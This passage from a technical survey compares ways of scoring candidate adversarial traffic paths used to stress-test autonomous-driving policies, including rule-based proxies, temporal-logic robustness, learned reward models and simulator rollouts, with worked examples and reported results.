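$$\hat{J}(Y^{\text{adv}}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{R}(Y^{\text{ego}}_i, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

ADV-0 treats the stored paths as a sample of how the ego currently drives and gives them equal weight, which avoids the problem with CAT's path weights.

### A worked example with four candidates

In an invented example, the ego vehicle has a 60-metre route through a junction and two stored paths. It keeps its speed on E1 and brakes early on E2. The ego succeeds at 57 metres, which is 95% of the route, so a stored path that the candidate does not touch scores 57 + 10 = 67.

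| Candidate | Score on E1 | Score on E2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hits at 30 m: 20 | misses: 67 | 43.5 |
| B | hits at 20 m: 10 | hits at 18 m: 8 | 9 |
| C, which waits at the junction edge | misses: 67 | misses: 67 | 67 |
| D | hits at 45 m: 35 | misses: 67 | 51 |

The proxy ranks B as the most harmful, followed by A, D and C. For testing, ADV-0 takes the candidate with the lowest score. During training, it draws one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(-\hat{J}/\tau)$, the second factor in the ideal adversary's formula. It sets $\tau$ to 0.1 to keep some variety in the attacks. But if the formula uses the scores in the table's units, a difference of one point gives odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. ADV-0 would then almost always choose B, and other candidates would have a real chance only if their scores were very close to the lowest. More variety would require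 rescaling the scores first.

CAT would rank the four candidates in the same order if they were equally probable and both paths had equal weight. Suppose the ego drives at 10 m/s on E1 and B hits it on E2 after 2.5 seconds. Before they are multiplied by the candidates' probabilities, CAT's scores are then 1.60 for B, 0.74 for A, 0.64 for D and 0 for C.

The two rules can still disagree. If the forecasting network gives B a probability of 2% and A a probability of 10%, CAT picks A. ADV-0 doesn't use these probabilities in its draw, because it treats the candidates as samples from the generator, and likely paths would appear more often among such samples. But DenseTNT filters out near-duplicates before it returns its 32 paths, so an unlikely path may count as much as a likely one.

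ADV-0 also favours early collisions more strongly than CAT does. For example, a candidate that hits E1 at 10 metres and misses E2 has a mean of 33.5, while one that hits both paths at 55 metres has a mean of 45. ADV-0 ranks the first candidate higher. If the late collisions come after 5.5 and 6.5 seconds, CAT ranks the second candidate higher, with a total of 1.10 against 0.90 for the first.

Five stored paths are a small sample. If the ego drives as in E1 half the time and as in E2 otherwise, candidate A's mean over five paths has a standard error of about 10.5 points. Comparisons between candidates are more reliable than individual means because every candidate is scored on the same five paths. D scores 15 points more than A on every path like E1 and the same as A on every path like E2, so D never ranks as more harmful than A, whichever five paths are stored.

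When ADV-0 retrains its generator on pairs of candidates, it also requires that the scores in each pair differ by more than 5 points and the paths be more than 2 metres apart. This keeps small errors in the proxy from determining which candidate counts as worse.

### What the score costs

Scoring $M$ contexts with $K$ candidates per context, $N$ stored paths and $T$ time steps takes $M \times K \times N \times T$ box checks. With 32 candidates, 5 paths and 80 steps, one context needs 12,800 checks. The checks are independent of each other, so a graphics processor can do many at once.

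The stored paths also take little memory. A path has two coordinates and a heading for each step, so five paths take 1,200 numbers per context, or about two megabytes for all 400 training contexts.

PPO, one of the six reinforcement learning algorithms in the experiments, updates the ego every 4,096 steps, and ADV-0 retrains its generator after every fifth update, so a training run of one million steps includes about 49 rounds of retraining. If each round scores five batches of 32 contexts, the whole run requires scoring about 7,800 contexts, with about 100 million box checks. Simulating the same candidates would take 250,000 rollouts, or up to 20 million simulator steps in addition to the one million used for training.

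*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* gives training times on two RTX A6000 graphics processors:

| Method | Training time | Steps per hour | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4.0 h | 250,000 | 18.9 GB |
| ADV-0 without generator retraining | 4.5 h | 222,200 | 20.7 GB |
| ADV-0 with generator retraining | 5.9 h | 169,500 | 23.4 GB |

These times give only an upper limit on the time the estimator takes, since the 48% by which ADV-0 exceeds CAT covers the whole system, including scoring and retraining. The extra 1.4 hours in the last row include generating more candidates, scoring them and updating the generator's network. CAT also compares candidates with stored paths, so the half hour between the first two rows is the difference between two complete systems that both use hand-written scores. A run with no adversary, or one with the same generator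 and a different estimator, would show more about how long the scoring takes.

### Where the proxy departs from the reward

The proxy imitates the reward that the ego receives in the simulator, but it leaves some parts out and simplifies others.

The missing speed term is the least important difference. Summed over time, the term is a fixed multiple of the distance driven, whichever unit ADV-0 uses for speed. With MetaDrive's standard scaling, it adds about 0.045 points per metre, or 2.6 points over 57 metres. Leaving it out therefore mostly rescales the credit for progress and seldom changes how the candidates rank.

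The limit of 10 metres to the side is a cruder approximation. ADV-0's reward penalises the ego for leaving the drivable road, wherever the edge is. By default, MetaDrive's environment for recorded traffic ends a drive once the ego is more than 4 metres from the recorded path. Ten metres is nearly three lane widths, so the ego can be well off the road before it exceeds the proxy's limit.

Suppose a stored drive left the road after 40 metres, with the ego 5 metres to the side. Its simulator score was 40 − 10 = 30 points, but the proxy gives 40 to every candidate that misses this path. The scores of candidates that hit the path don't change, so hitting it appears ten points more harmful than it is. The error does not affect the order of two candidates that both miss the path, but it can affect the choice between a candidate that hits this path and one that hits a different one.

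The proxy misses collisions near the end of the route because of the 95% rule. If a candidate hits the ego 58 metres into the 60-metre route, the proxy has already stopped and scored 67, while the simulator gives 58 − 10 = 48. The proxy's sum also has no discount, so events late in a drive count for more than they do in the return that the ego learns to maximise.

The proxy also leaves out other traffic. It checks for contact only between the ego and the adversary, but the reward penalises a collision with any vehicle or object. If a candidate would make the ego swerve into a third car, that crash does not raise the candidate's proxy score.

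The largest departure by far is that the ego on a stored path cannot react to the new candidate. Candidate A scored 43.5 because it hits an ego that keeps its speed. A real ego might detect A, slow down and still finish, for a return of 67. Candidate C scored 67 because it touches nothing, but a cautious ego might slow down for a car waiting at the junction and cover only 25 metres in eight seconds, for a return of 25. The proxy would then have ranked A and C in the wrong order.

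CAT has the same problem. Its middle factor should depend on the candidate, but the ego drove the stored paths with different traffic around it, so in practice the factor doesn't. Complete reversals like the one between A and C are probably not the norm, since the proxy's ranking correlated at 0.77 with the oracle returns in ADV-0's evaluation. But each reversal gives the generator a wrong label to learn from.

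### Temporal logic

In ADV-0's formula, a candidate that misses the ego vehicle by 10 centimetres scores the same as one that stays 50 metres away. Other hand-written scores can measure how close a candidate came to success.

*Metric temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must happen in a drive and when. A program can check such a statement against a drive and compute its *robustness*, a number that is positive if the statement holds and negative if it doesn't. The further the number is from zero, the wider the margin by which the statement holds or fails.

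Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, apply this to an adversary that drives in front of a line of victim vehicles. The attack succeeds if the gap between two victims at some point falls to the safety distance or below, while the adversary always keeps its own safety distance. Under the usual rules, "at some point" becomes a maximum over time, "always" becomes a minimum, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. This gives

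$$\rho = \min\left(\max_{t,\,i \ge 1}\left(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{i,i+1}(t)\right),\; \min_t\left(d_{0,1}(t) - d_{\text{safe}}\right)\right)$$

where vehicle 0 is the adversary and $d_{i,i+1}$ is the gap between neighbouring vehicles. With a safety distance of 5 metres, suppose two victims come within 3 metres of each other and the adversary's own gap never drops below 6. The two parts are then 2 and 1, so $\rho = 1$ and the attack succeeds. If the victims had never come closer than 7 metres, $\rho$ would be −2. If they had stayed 20 metres apart, it would be −15.

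This statement improves on a plain collision score because an adversary cannot satisfy it by ramming the nearest car. But Chang and colleagues' final reward uses only the sign of $\rho$, giving the adversary one fixed value at the end of a drive if $\rho$ is positive and another if it is not. Before that, the adversary earns points for its own progress and speed. An adversary that almost satisfies the statement therefore gets the same final reward as one that fails completely, even though their robustness values differ.

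Scoring with a hand-written formula is slow if the formula needs a simulated drive. Chang and colleagues compute robustness on simulator runs, which took 2.2 to 7.3 seconds on average, depending on the scenario and the search method. At that speed, scoring 32 candidates one after another would take one to four minutes.

### Costs with a gradient

A hand-written score can also shape a path while the generator is still producing it. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic paths over 20 small steps. During the later steps, the program calculates how the score would change if each point of the adversary's path moved slightly, then shifts the path in the direction that improves the score.

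This only works if small shifts change the cost. An overlap test is useless here, because a small shift usually leaves two separate rectangles separate. One of the costs in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* therefore uses a smooth function of time and distance:

$$E_{\text{TTC}} = -\sum_{k} \exp\left(-\frac{t_k^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d_k^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

For each step $k$ of the planned path, $t_k$ is the time until the two vehicles would be closest if both kept their speed and direction, and $d_k$ is the distance between them at that moment. The constants $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_d$ set how quickly the effect fades. The cost is lowest when the vehicles would come very close very soon.

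Minimising this cost directly can make the adversary aim at the ego's current position, which often leads to abrupt or unavoidable collisions. The program therefore compares the adversary's position at step $k$ with the ego's position a few steps later. The adversary then tries to cut off the ego further along its path, which gives the ego more time to respond.

Other costs describe a manoeuvre. For a cut-in, the cost is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego's lane. For braking, it is the average squared distance the adversary is ahead of where it would be at a chosen lower speed. Another cost keeps the adversary on the road. The program can switch between manoeuvres during a drive.

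In a test on 25 scenes, the adversary combined a cut-in with braking. Collisions caused by the ego vehicle rose from 4% to 23% for one planner and from 4% to 26% for another. The difference between the planners with the adversary present is less than one scene, and the researchers selected the scenes by hand, so the test shows that the method can cause failures but not which planner is safer.

The cut-in and braking costs measure how closely the adversary follows the intended manoeuvre and contain no term for harm to the ego. A low cost therefore does not mean that the ego's return will be low. To find the return, the developer still has to run the drive, as in this test, or estimate it separately.

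## Scoring with a learned model

Unlike a stored path, a learned model can estimate how the ego would respond to a new candidate, if its training data contain similar encounters. The developer collects drives in which an ego reacted to an adversary, then trains a neural network to predict each drive's outcome from information available before it began. The trained network can then score new candidates without a simulator run.

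Candidate C in the earlier example, the car waiting at the junction, shows the possible gain. A network trained on drives in which a cautious ego slowed for waiting cars could predict a return of 25 instead of the proxy's 67.

### What the developer has to choose

A designer must first decide what the network should predict. The return is the obvious target, but SEAL predicts closeness and changes in the ego's path, Mei and colleagues predict the ego's chance of success, and *SaFeR* predicts whether any escape exists. A network can also learn a target that is hard to write as a formula, such as how much a manoeuvre resembles those seen in real crashes.

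The developer then needs drives to train the network on. Drives by the ego under test show how it behaves, but each one takes a simulator run, and they go out of date as the ego trains. A simple substitute driver can produce the data in advance, though the network then learns the substitute's reactions. The search runs only the candidate it selects, so the stored drives contain mostly harmful candidates, while the network has to score all 32, including the harmless ones. Running a few random candidates as well would help fill this gap.

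The model's inputs must describe the candidate and the context. They should also describe the ego, because otherwise the model makes the same prediction for a cautious ego and a bold one. A path the ego took earlier in the same context is a convenient description because the search already stores several such paths.

The network can learn to mostly ignore the adversary's path if the developer trains it on the ego's path from the same drive whose return it must predict. That path shows how far the ego got and where it stopped, which almost determines the return. When the network later scores 32 candidates against one stored ego path, it may give them nearly equal scores. Using an ego path from an earlier drive avoids the problem, because the network then has to learn how the adversary changes the drive in order to predict the return.

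The last decision is when to retrain. A network that minimises squared error predicts the average outcome of similar drives. Suppose the ego used to crash in a certain kind of attack, with a return of 20, and later learned to yield, with a return of 67. If the training data contain equal numbers of crashes and yields, the network predicts 43.5, which is wrong for both the old ego and the current one. Training only on recent drives removes the old outcomes but leaves fewer examples.

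### Predicting the return directly

The plainest design is the RewardModel in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, an alternative to ADV-0's rule-based proxy. The network takes the context, an ego path and an adversary path, and outputs one number:

$$\hat{J} = \mathcal{M}(X,\, Y^{\text{ego}},\, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

It learns by supervised regression on past drives, which means that training adjusts the network until its outputs are close to the recorded returns. With squared error, the quantity to minimise is the average of

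$$\left(\mathcal{M}(X,\, Y^{\text{ego}},\, Y^{\text{adv}}) - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is the return that the simulator measured.

The recorded returns reflect everything that the hand-written proxy leaves out, such as crashes with a third vehicle. Collecting them also requires no extra drives during training, because the ego already learns from these drives. But a training run may yield only about 31 drives per context, and each drive supplies a single number. In ADV-0's tests, the RewardModel ranked candidates less accurately than the rule-based proxy.

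### SEAL: closeness and reaction

Stoler and colleagues chose two targets that they can compute from any pair of paths. After drive $k$, the scores are

$$f_{\text{coll}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{b}\min_t \left\lVert Y^{\text{ego},k}_t - Y^{\text{adv},k}_t \right\rVert\right)$$

$$f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{b}\sum_t \left\lVert Y^{\text{ego},k-1}_t - Y^{\text{ego},k}_t \right\rVert\right)$$

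Both scores, $f_{\text{coll}}$ and $f_{\text{diff}}$, lie between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a more critical scenario. The constant $b$, set to 8, controls how quickly the scores change with distance. If the vehicles are 4 metres apart at their closest, $f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-0.5} = 0.61$. If the ego's positions differ from those in its previous drive by 8 metres, summed over all time steps, $f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-1} = 0.63$. The total is 1.24 out of a possible 2.

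Unlike an overlap test, $f_{\text{coll}}$ gives near misses higher scores than wide ones. For example, a closest approach of 20 metres scores only 0.08. But it uses the distance between single points, so the side-by-side pass and the crossing collision in the earlier 3-metre example both score 0.69.

The second formula has a larger weakness, because it adds up the differences instead of averaging them. Over eight seconds at ten steps per second, a total difference of 8 metres is only 10 centimetres per step. An ego that is half a metre from its earlier path on average has a total of 40 metres and scores 0.99. An emergency stop can hardly score higher, so the formula barely distinguishes it from light braking.

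The comparison with the previous drive can also mislead. If the ego made an emergency stop last time and drives normally now, its path has changed as much as if it had driven normally first and then stopped. A harmless candidate can therefore score well if it follows a harmful one.

Both formulas need a finished drive, so SEAL trains a network to predict their values from an earlier ego path and the proposed adversary path. It repeats the prediction for the ego's last five paths in the context and averages:

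$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left[\hat{f}_{\text{coll}}\left(Y^{\text{ego}}_j, Y^{\text{adv}}_i\right) + \hat{f}_{\text{diff}}\left(Y^{\text{ego}}_j, Y^{\text{adv}}_i\right)\right]$$

With 32 candidates, that makes 160 predictions per context. The network's encoder, modelled on VectorNet, takes paths as polylines (chains of short line segments) and summarises them. A small feed-forward network then turns the summary into the two values. Training minimises the squared error of their sum, and the ranking uses only that sum.

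In the training drives, every vehicle follows MetaDrive's version of IDM, the hand-written reactive controller, so a single simulation supplies examples from many vehicles. Using IDM lets SEAL treat the ego as a black box and collect its data before the ego's training begins. But the network learns how an IDM driver responds. The ego's past paths add information about where this ego tends to go, but much less about how it would react to something new.

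ADV-0's comparison of generators suggests that SEAL depends less than CAT on an ego that cannot react. Against a replayed ego, SEAL caused collisions in 59.1% of scenes and CAT in 90.1%. Against an ego trained by reinforcement learning, the rates were almost equal, at 37.6% for SEAL and 36.8% for CAT. Against IDM, SEAL caused fewer collisions than CAT (36.7% versus 43.1%), even though SEAL's network had trained on IDM's reactions. The IDM ego's average return, however, was about the same under both attacks.

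These figures don't measure the effect of the learned score alone, because SEAL also changes how the adversary moves. In CAT the adversary follows the chosen candidate exactly, while in SEAL it does so only until shortly before the expected moment of greatest risk. A second policy then takes over, using the candidate as a route and choosing from short manoeuvres, or "skills", learned from simulated drives that ended in collisions or near misses.

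Stoler and colleagues tested the two changes separately in an ablation. They tried the learned score and CAT's overlap rule with adversaries that used the harmful skills, used skills from safe drives, or followed a fixed path. The overlap rule with a fixed path is CAT. Egos trained with both the learned score and the harmful skills drove best in all five test settings, and Stoler and colleagues conclude that both parts appear to be needed. This supports using the learned score for training, but the experiment measured how well the egos drove afterward and did not show how accurate the score's predictions were.

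### Steering a generator with a learned score

Unlike an overlap test, a network can also supply a gradient that shows how to change a path to make it more harmful. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a network in place of the hand-written objective functions that guide other diffusion models. For each background vehicle, its diffusion model produces a latent code, a short list of numbers that a decoder turns into a path. A second, much smaller network scores the codes while the diffusion model is still producing them.

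The scoring network is a *Q-network*, which predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here the state summarises the map and the recent motion of the vehicles, and the action is the latent code. The reward is the adversary's. It is positive for a collision with the target vehicle, and a penalty applies when background vehicles hit each other or leave the road. Training moves $Q(s_t, a_t)$ towards

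$$R_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

which is the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the best code at the next one. Because the second term is the network's own forecast, it can learn from single steps without waiting for the end of a drive. Errors in the forecast also feed back into the training target.

At each denoising step, the program shifts the predicted mean of the code, $\mu$, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest:

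$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\, \nabla_{\mu} Q(s, \mu)$$

The factor $\Sigma$ is the variance of the noise at that step, so the shifts are larger early on, when the code is still mostly noise.

Xie and colleagues first train the Q-network on driving logs, without a planner. They pick a random recorded vehicle as the target, replay its actions and generate the other vehicles from random codes. Because the target's actions are replayed, the network learns at this stage to cause collisions with a vehicle that cannot react. Cached ego paths have the same limitation. The researchers then adapt the Q-network in a short warm-up against the real planner, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. In their tests, the collision rate rose for every new planner within 90 warm-up steps.

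Xie and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between planners by preparing them against one planner and running them against another. The table shows how often a rule-based planner crashed under attacks built for each planner. SimNet and TrafficSim are neural traffic models that served as planners. AdvSim searches directly over the background vehicles' actions, and Adv-RL trains an attacking driver by reinforcement learning.

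| Attack | Built for the rule-based planner | Built for SimNet | Built for TrafficSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 18.54% | 16.20% | 15.96% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 9.56% | 10.03% |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 10.74% | 9.62% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 11.03% | 11.50% |

AdvDiffuser's attacks transferred between planners without any loss, but they were weak. Without an attack, the planner crashed in 8.45% of recorded scenes. AdvDiffuser's rates all match whole numbers of scenes out of 426, which would mean 36 crashes without an attack and 47 with one. With only 11 added crashes, transfer could not weaken the attack by much. AdvSim still caused many more crashes, even when Xie and colleagues built its attacks for a different planner from the one tested. AdvDiffuser did produce more plausible traffic, with collisions between background vehicles at 0.27% against AdvSim's 0.94%, and it ran at more than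 ten updates per second, which neither AdvSim nor STRIVE reached.

STRIVE also uses a learned model, but as a stand-in for the planner. Its search requires a gradient showing how the ego's path would change if another vehicle moved slightly, which an ordinary planner doesn't provide. STRIVE therefore uses its learned traffic model to forecast the ego's path along with those of the other vehicles. The search adjusts the other vehicles' latent codes to bring those vehicles closer to the ego's forecast path. It also runs the real planner and pulls the forecast towards the path the planner drove.

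The network thus guides the search, and the planner keeps it accurate. Running the planner repeatedly also makes the method slow. Xie and colleagues gave STRIVE 20 rounds of optimization. The table shows that when those rounds used the wrong planner, STRIVE caused one to three fewer crashes in about 426 scenes, a difference too small to show that the wrong planner made STRIVE less effective.

### The ego's own critic

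Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network, the *critic*, to predict the ego's return. They use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proposes using the ego's Q-network as an estimator for more complex interactions and rewards, but leaves testing this to future work.

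A critic cannot rank candidates at the start of a drive. All 32 share the same context, and the ego does not observe where the adversary will go, so the critic gives every candidate the same value. The developer has to move some way into the drive first. One possible estimate combines $k$ steps along a stored path with the critic's forecast of the rest:

$$\hat{J}(Y^{\text{adv}}) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^k\, Q\left(s_k,\, \pi_\theta(s_k)\right)$$

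Here $s_k$ is what the ego would observe if it were at step $k$ of its stored path and the adversary were at step $k$ of the candidate.

In the earlier example, candidate A hits the ego 30 metres along path E1, where the ego drives at 10 m/s, and the rule-based proxy gives this pair 20 points. Suppose the developer instead stops counting points one second before contact, when the ego has earned 20 points for 20 metres of progress, and adds a critic's prediction of the rest. If the current ego would brake and still finish, an accurate critic predicts another 47 points, for a total of 67 without the discount. If the ego would crash, the critic predicts 10 points of progress minus the penalty of 10, so the total stays at 20. The proxy gives 20 points in both cases.

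The result depends on $k$. If the developer stops too early, $s_k$ does not yet show what the adversary will do, and the critic averages over everything that similar vehicles did in training, but stopping too late leaves the ego no room to react. Computing $s_k$ also takes more work than an overlap test. In ADV-0, the ego observes its own motion, its route and the readings of 30 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres, so the program must recreate those readings for every candidate.

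A critic needs no additional drives, and it changes whenever the ego is updated, so it stays more current than a separate reward model. Its forecasts can still be poor, as Rutherford and colleagues suspected was true of their robot's critic. Some egos have no critic, including hand-written planners and egos trained with GRPO, one of the six algorithms in ADV-0's experiments.

### Learning from real crashes

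The designs described so far predict quantities that a program can compute after the drive. Other targets are harder to define. Drivers in real accidents misjudge gaps, notice each other too late or brake just enough to soften the impact, and a score based on distance does not measure these behaviors.

*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-written score with a measure of how closely a candidate resembles behaviour that raised the danger in recorded traffic. Its network represents each manoeuvre as an *embedding*, a point in a 16-dimensional space where similar manoeuvres should lie close together.

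Stoler and colleagues first train the network on ordinary traffic from the Waymo dataset. A hand-written rule labels each vehicle's behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe by comparing the danger score for what the vehicle did with the score for what would have happened if it had continued in its lane at constant speed. Training pulls behaviours with the same label together in the network's embedding and pushes those with different labels apart. Stoler and colleagues then adjust the embedding with 385 vehicle paths from about 144 crash scenes, which they extracted from surveillance videos and labelled by hand.

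To score candidate $i$, they combine it with each of the ego's $K$ most recent paths, up to five, find the resulting points $v_i^{(k)}$ and compute

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{dist}\left(v_i^{(k)},\, V_{\text{unsafe}}\right)$$

where $\text{dist}$ is the average distance to the nearest unsafe examples. It uses the nearest 8 when RCG replaces the score in SEAL and the nearest 15 in CAT. The candidate with the smallest $d_i$ wins.

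A manoeuvre can resemble a crash without affecting the ego vehicle being tested. RCG therefore first uses a hand-written filter to cut the 32 candidates to the six that come closest to the ego's past paths. It then uses the learned score only to choose among those six.

Stoler and colleagues trained egos with both systems, with and without the new score, and tested them in seven settings. The table gives the averages.

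| Outcome | CAT | CAT with RCG | SEAL | SEAL with RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 36.8% | 40.4% | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Crash | 28.5% | 28.6% | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Off road | 34.7% | 31.0% | 28.9% | 26.5% |

Success rose by an average of 9.2% in relative terms, or 3.6 percentage points for CAT and 3.0 for SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came from egos leaving the road less often. One explanation is that an ego trained on less extreme attacks swerves less.

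The CAT result directly compares a learned score with a hand-written one, because the adversary follows a fixed path from the same forecasting network in both versions. RCG did at least as well in all 14 comparisons across the two systems. But these comparisons are not independent, since each method had only four training runs, and the standard deviations between runs range from 2 to 11 points.

Such results can vary considerably between experiments, as SEAL's advantage over CAT shows. Averaged over the same five test settings, SEAL's egos had a success rate 9.8 points higher than CAT's in the original SEAL experiments, but only 3.6 points higher in RCG's. The first figure compares interquartile means and the second ordinary means, both from four runs.

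The crash videos account for RCG's lead over SEAL. When trained only on ordinary traffic, the embedding gave a success rate of 38.4%, below the 39.8% from SEAL's own score. Adding the videos raised it to 42.8%. Even then, the embedding sorts behaviour only loosely by safety. A simple classifier using the embedding chose the right label 46.8% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among three roughly equal groups.

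### Learning who caused the accident

Fault is another target that is hard to express as a formula. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains adversaries to produce a particular kind of accident, such as a collision while the tested vehicle changes lanes to the left. It counts an accident as effective only if the tested vehicle was responsible. A large language model writes a reward function for each accident type, but the adversaries often exploit gaps in it. In one case, 62% of the recorded drives were ineffective.

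Qiu and colleagues therefore add a reward model that learns from pairs of drives. In each pair, $\sigma^1$ is an effective accident of the intended type, and $\sigma^2$ is either ineffective or of another type. The model gives every step of a drive a reward $\hat{r}$, and the probability that it prefers the first drive is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

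where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$. If the rewards add up to 3 for the first drive and 1 for the second, the probability is 0.88. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all pairs, which widens the difference. ADV-0 uses pairs to train its generator, whereas AED uses them to train the score.

Qiu and colleagues take the drives from adversaries they have trained in parallel for different accident types, so nobody has to compare pairs by hand. Written criteria for fault and accident type determine which drives count as positive examples, so the reward model cannot identify fault more accurately than those criteria do. But it provides a reward at every step, which can guide an adversary long before any accident happens. The adversary then trains on both rewards together, with a penalty for accidents of the wrong type.

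Qiu and colleagues tested 36 combinations of road layout, accident type, tested policy and number of adversaries. Adding the reward model raised the share of effective accidents in 29 of them, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in four, by less than three percentage points each. In the best case, left lane changes on a highway with three adversaries, the share rose from 32.2% to 88.9%.

The results were much weaker on a roundabout, where the share never exceeded 25%. An older system with a hand-written reward sometimes did better there. Against one planner, it produced effective rear-end collisions in 13.9% of runs, compared with 3.3% for AED.

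### When a learned score is worth the cost

Learned scores have helped most where there is no good formula. Scoring with RCG's embedding produced better egos than scoring with CAT's overlap rule, and AED's reward model corrected rewards that didn't capture fault. ADV-0's RewardModel instead had to reproduce a return that a formula already approximates well, and it did worse than the formula.

A likely reason is that an overlap test is exact for any two given paths, while a network has to learn from examples when two rectangles touch. Ten centimetres can decide whether the ego loses the rest of its return. A developer could leave that part to the formula and train the network only on the remaining error:

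$$\hat{J} = \hat{R}_{\text{proxy}} + \mathcal{M}(X,\, Y^{\text{ego}},\, Y^{\text{adv}})$$

The network would then learn to predict $R - \hat{R}_{\text{proxy}}$. For candidate C and the cautious ego, that difference is 25 − 67 = −42 points.

Collecting training data takes little extra simulation while the ego is still learning, but a finished ego has to be simulated specifically to produce them. A test with two drives in each of 100 contexts yields only 200 drives. Simulating every candidate would supply many more, but the developer would then have a measured return for each one and would not need an estimate. The network is worth training only if it will go on to score many other candidates.

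As the ego trains, a network becomes more outdated than the rule-based proxy. The proxy's scores change as soon as a new ego path enters the queue. A network can take the new path as an input, but what it has learned about reactions changes only with retraining. ADV-0 updates its generator throughout the ego's training, and each update would ideally use a reward model that matches the current ego. SEAL avoids this retraining by learning from IDM, whose behaviour never changes, but the ego may come to react differently from IDM.

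The candidates also change when the generator is retrained. In ADV-0, retraining raised the share of attacks in rare clusters (groups of unusual manoeuvres) from 14% to 25%. A network trained on earlier drives would have to score more and more manoeuvres that its data barely cover, and its output would not show that these scores are unreliable.

RCG should be less exposed to this problem because it scores candidates by their distance to known examples. An unusual candidate that is far from all of them gets a poor score, so the search passes over it. RCG will therefore also tend to miss failures that resemble nothing in its recordings.

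## Scoring by running the simulator

A rollout doesn't depend on earlier drives resembling the candidate, because the ego reacts to the candidate itself.

### One rollout, step by step

1. Reset the simulator to the starting state of the context.
2. Give the adversary its candidate path, or load the policy that will drive it.
3. Compute what the ego observes and pass it to the ego's policy, which returns steering, throttle and braking.
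4. Move every vehicle forward by one time step.
5. Compute the ego's reward for that step and add it to the total.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the ego arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time.

MetaDrive divides each second into ten time steps, so an eight-second drive needs up to 80 passes through steps 3 to 5. The final total is the oracle return.

Resetting the simulator between drives can introduce errors. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that runs many physical worlds on one graphics processor (GPU). Between drives, it moves the vehicles back to their starting positions, which is about ten times faster than rebuilding the scene. Occasionally, a vehicle keeps some speed or contact force from the previous drive for a physics step or two. The simulator also ignores collisions for the first 0.8 seconds, while the suspensions settle, so a candidate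 that hits the ego immediately would get no credit for the crash.

An adversary on a fixed path follows it whatever the ego does. This makes 32 candidates easy to compare, since only the path differs between runs, and the developer can replay the same attack against another ego. But the adversary may drive into an ego that has already stopped, where a human driver would have braked. The crash then lowers the return without revealing a mistake by the ego.

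An adversary with its own policy chooses an action at each step based on where the ego is now. It can pursue an ego that swerves, or brake to avoid an implausible crash. The return then measures how harmful the adversary's policy is in that context, rather than the harm from one path.

### Simulating again after choosing the attack

SAGE, one of the generators in ADV-0's tests, comes from Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. Their tests follow the two-drive procedure described earlier, with one drive to record the ego's path and one with the chosen attack in place. If the ego can react, they compute the attack's reward from the second drive:

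$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} 10\left(1 - \dfrac{t_{\text{coll}}}{T}\right) & \text{if the vehicles collide at step } t_{\text{coll}} \\ e^{-0.2\, d_{\min}} & \text{if they do not} \end{cases}$$

A collision halfway through the drive earns the adversary 5 points, and a closest approach of 4 metres earns 0.45.

The second drive changes the results considerably. Against a replayed ego, CAT's attacks had an average reward of 3.96 and SAGE's most aggressive setting had 4.12. Against an ego trained by reinforcement learning, the averages fell to 1.32 and 1.40. The generators' ranking can also change. AdvTrajOpt, which adjusts the adversary's path by gradient steps, hit the replayed ego more often than SEAL did (70% vs. 64%) but hit the learned ego less often (19% vs. 31%).

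Simulating again corrects the reported reward, but it happens after the generator has chosen an attack and doesn't change that choice. The procedure therefore takes only two drives per scene, or 740 for Nie and colleagues' 370 scenes. Recording the ego once and then simulating all 32 candidates in each scene would take 12,210 drives.

### Training an adversary on simulated drives

Other designs use rollouts during the search. *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) trains an adversary that drives ahead of the ego on a two-lane highway. The adversary starts as a copy of the ego, so it can already drive. The ego's policy stays frozen while the adversary learns.

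The adversary's reward has two parts. One part pays it for driving well, with a weight of 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. This is the ego's own reward without the collision penalty. The other part pays it for closing in on the ego:

$$R_{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} -\Delta v_x - 0.01 & \text{if } \Delta v_x > 0 \\ -|\Delta v_y| / 3 & \text{if } \Delta v_y \neq 0 \\ 1/(1+d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

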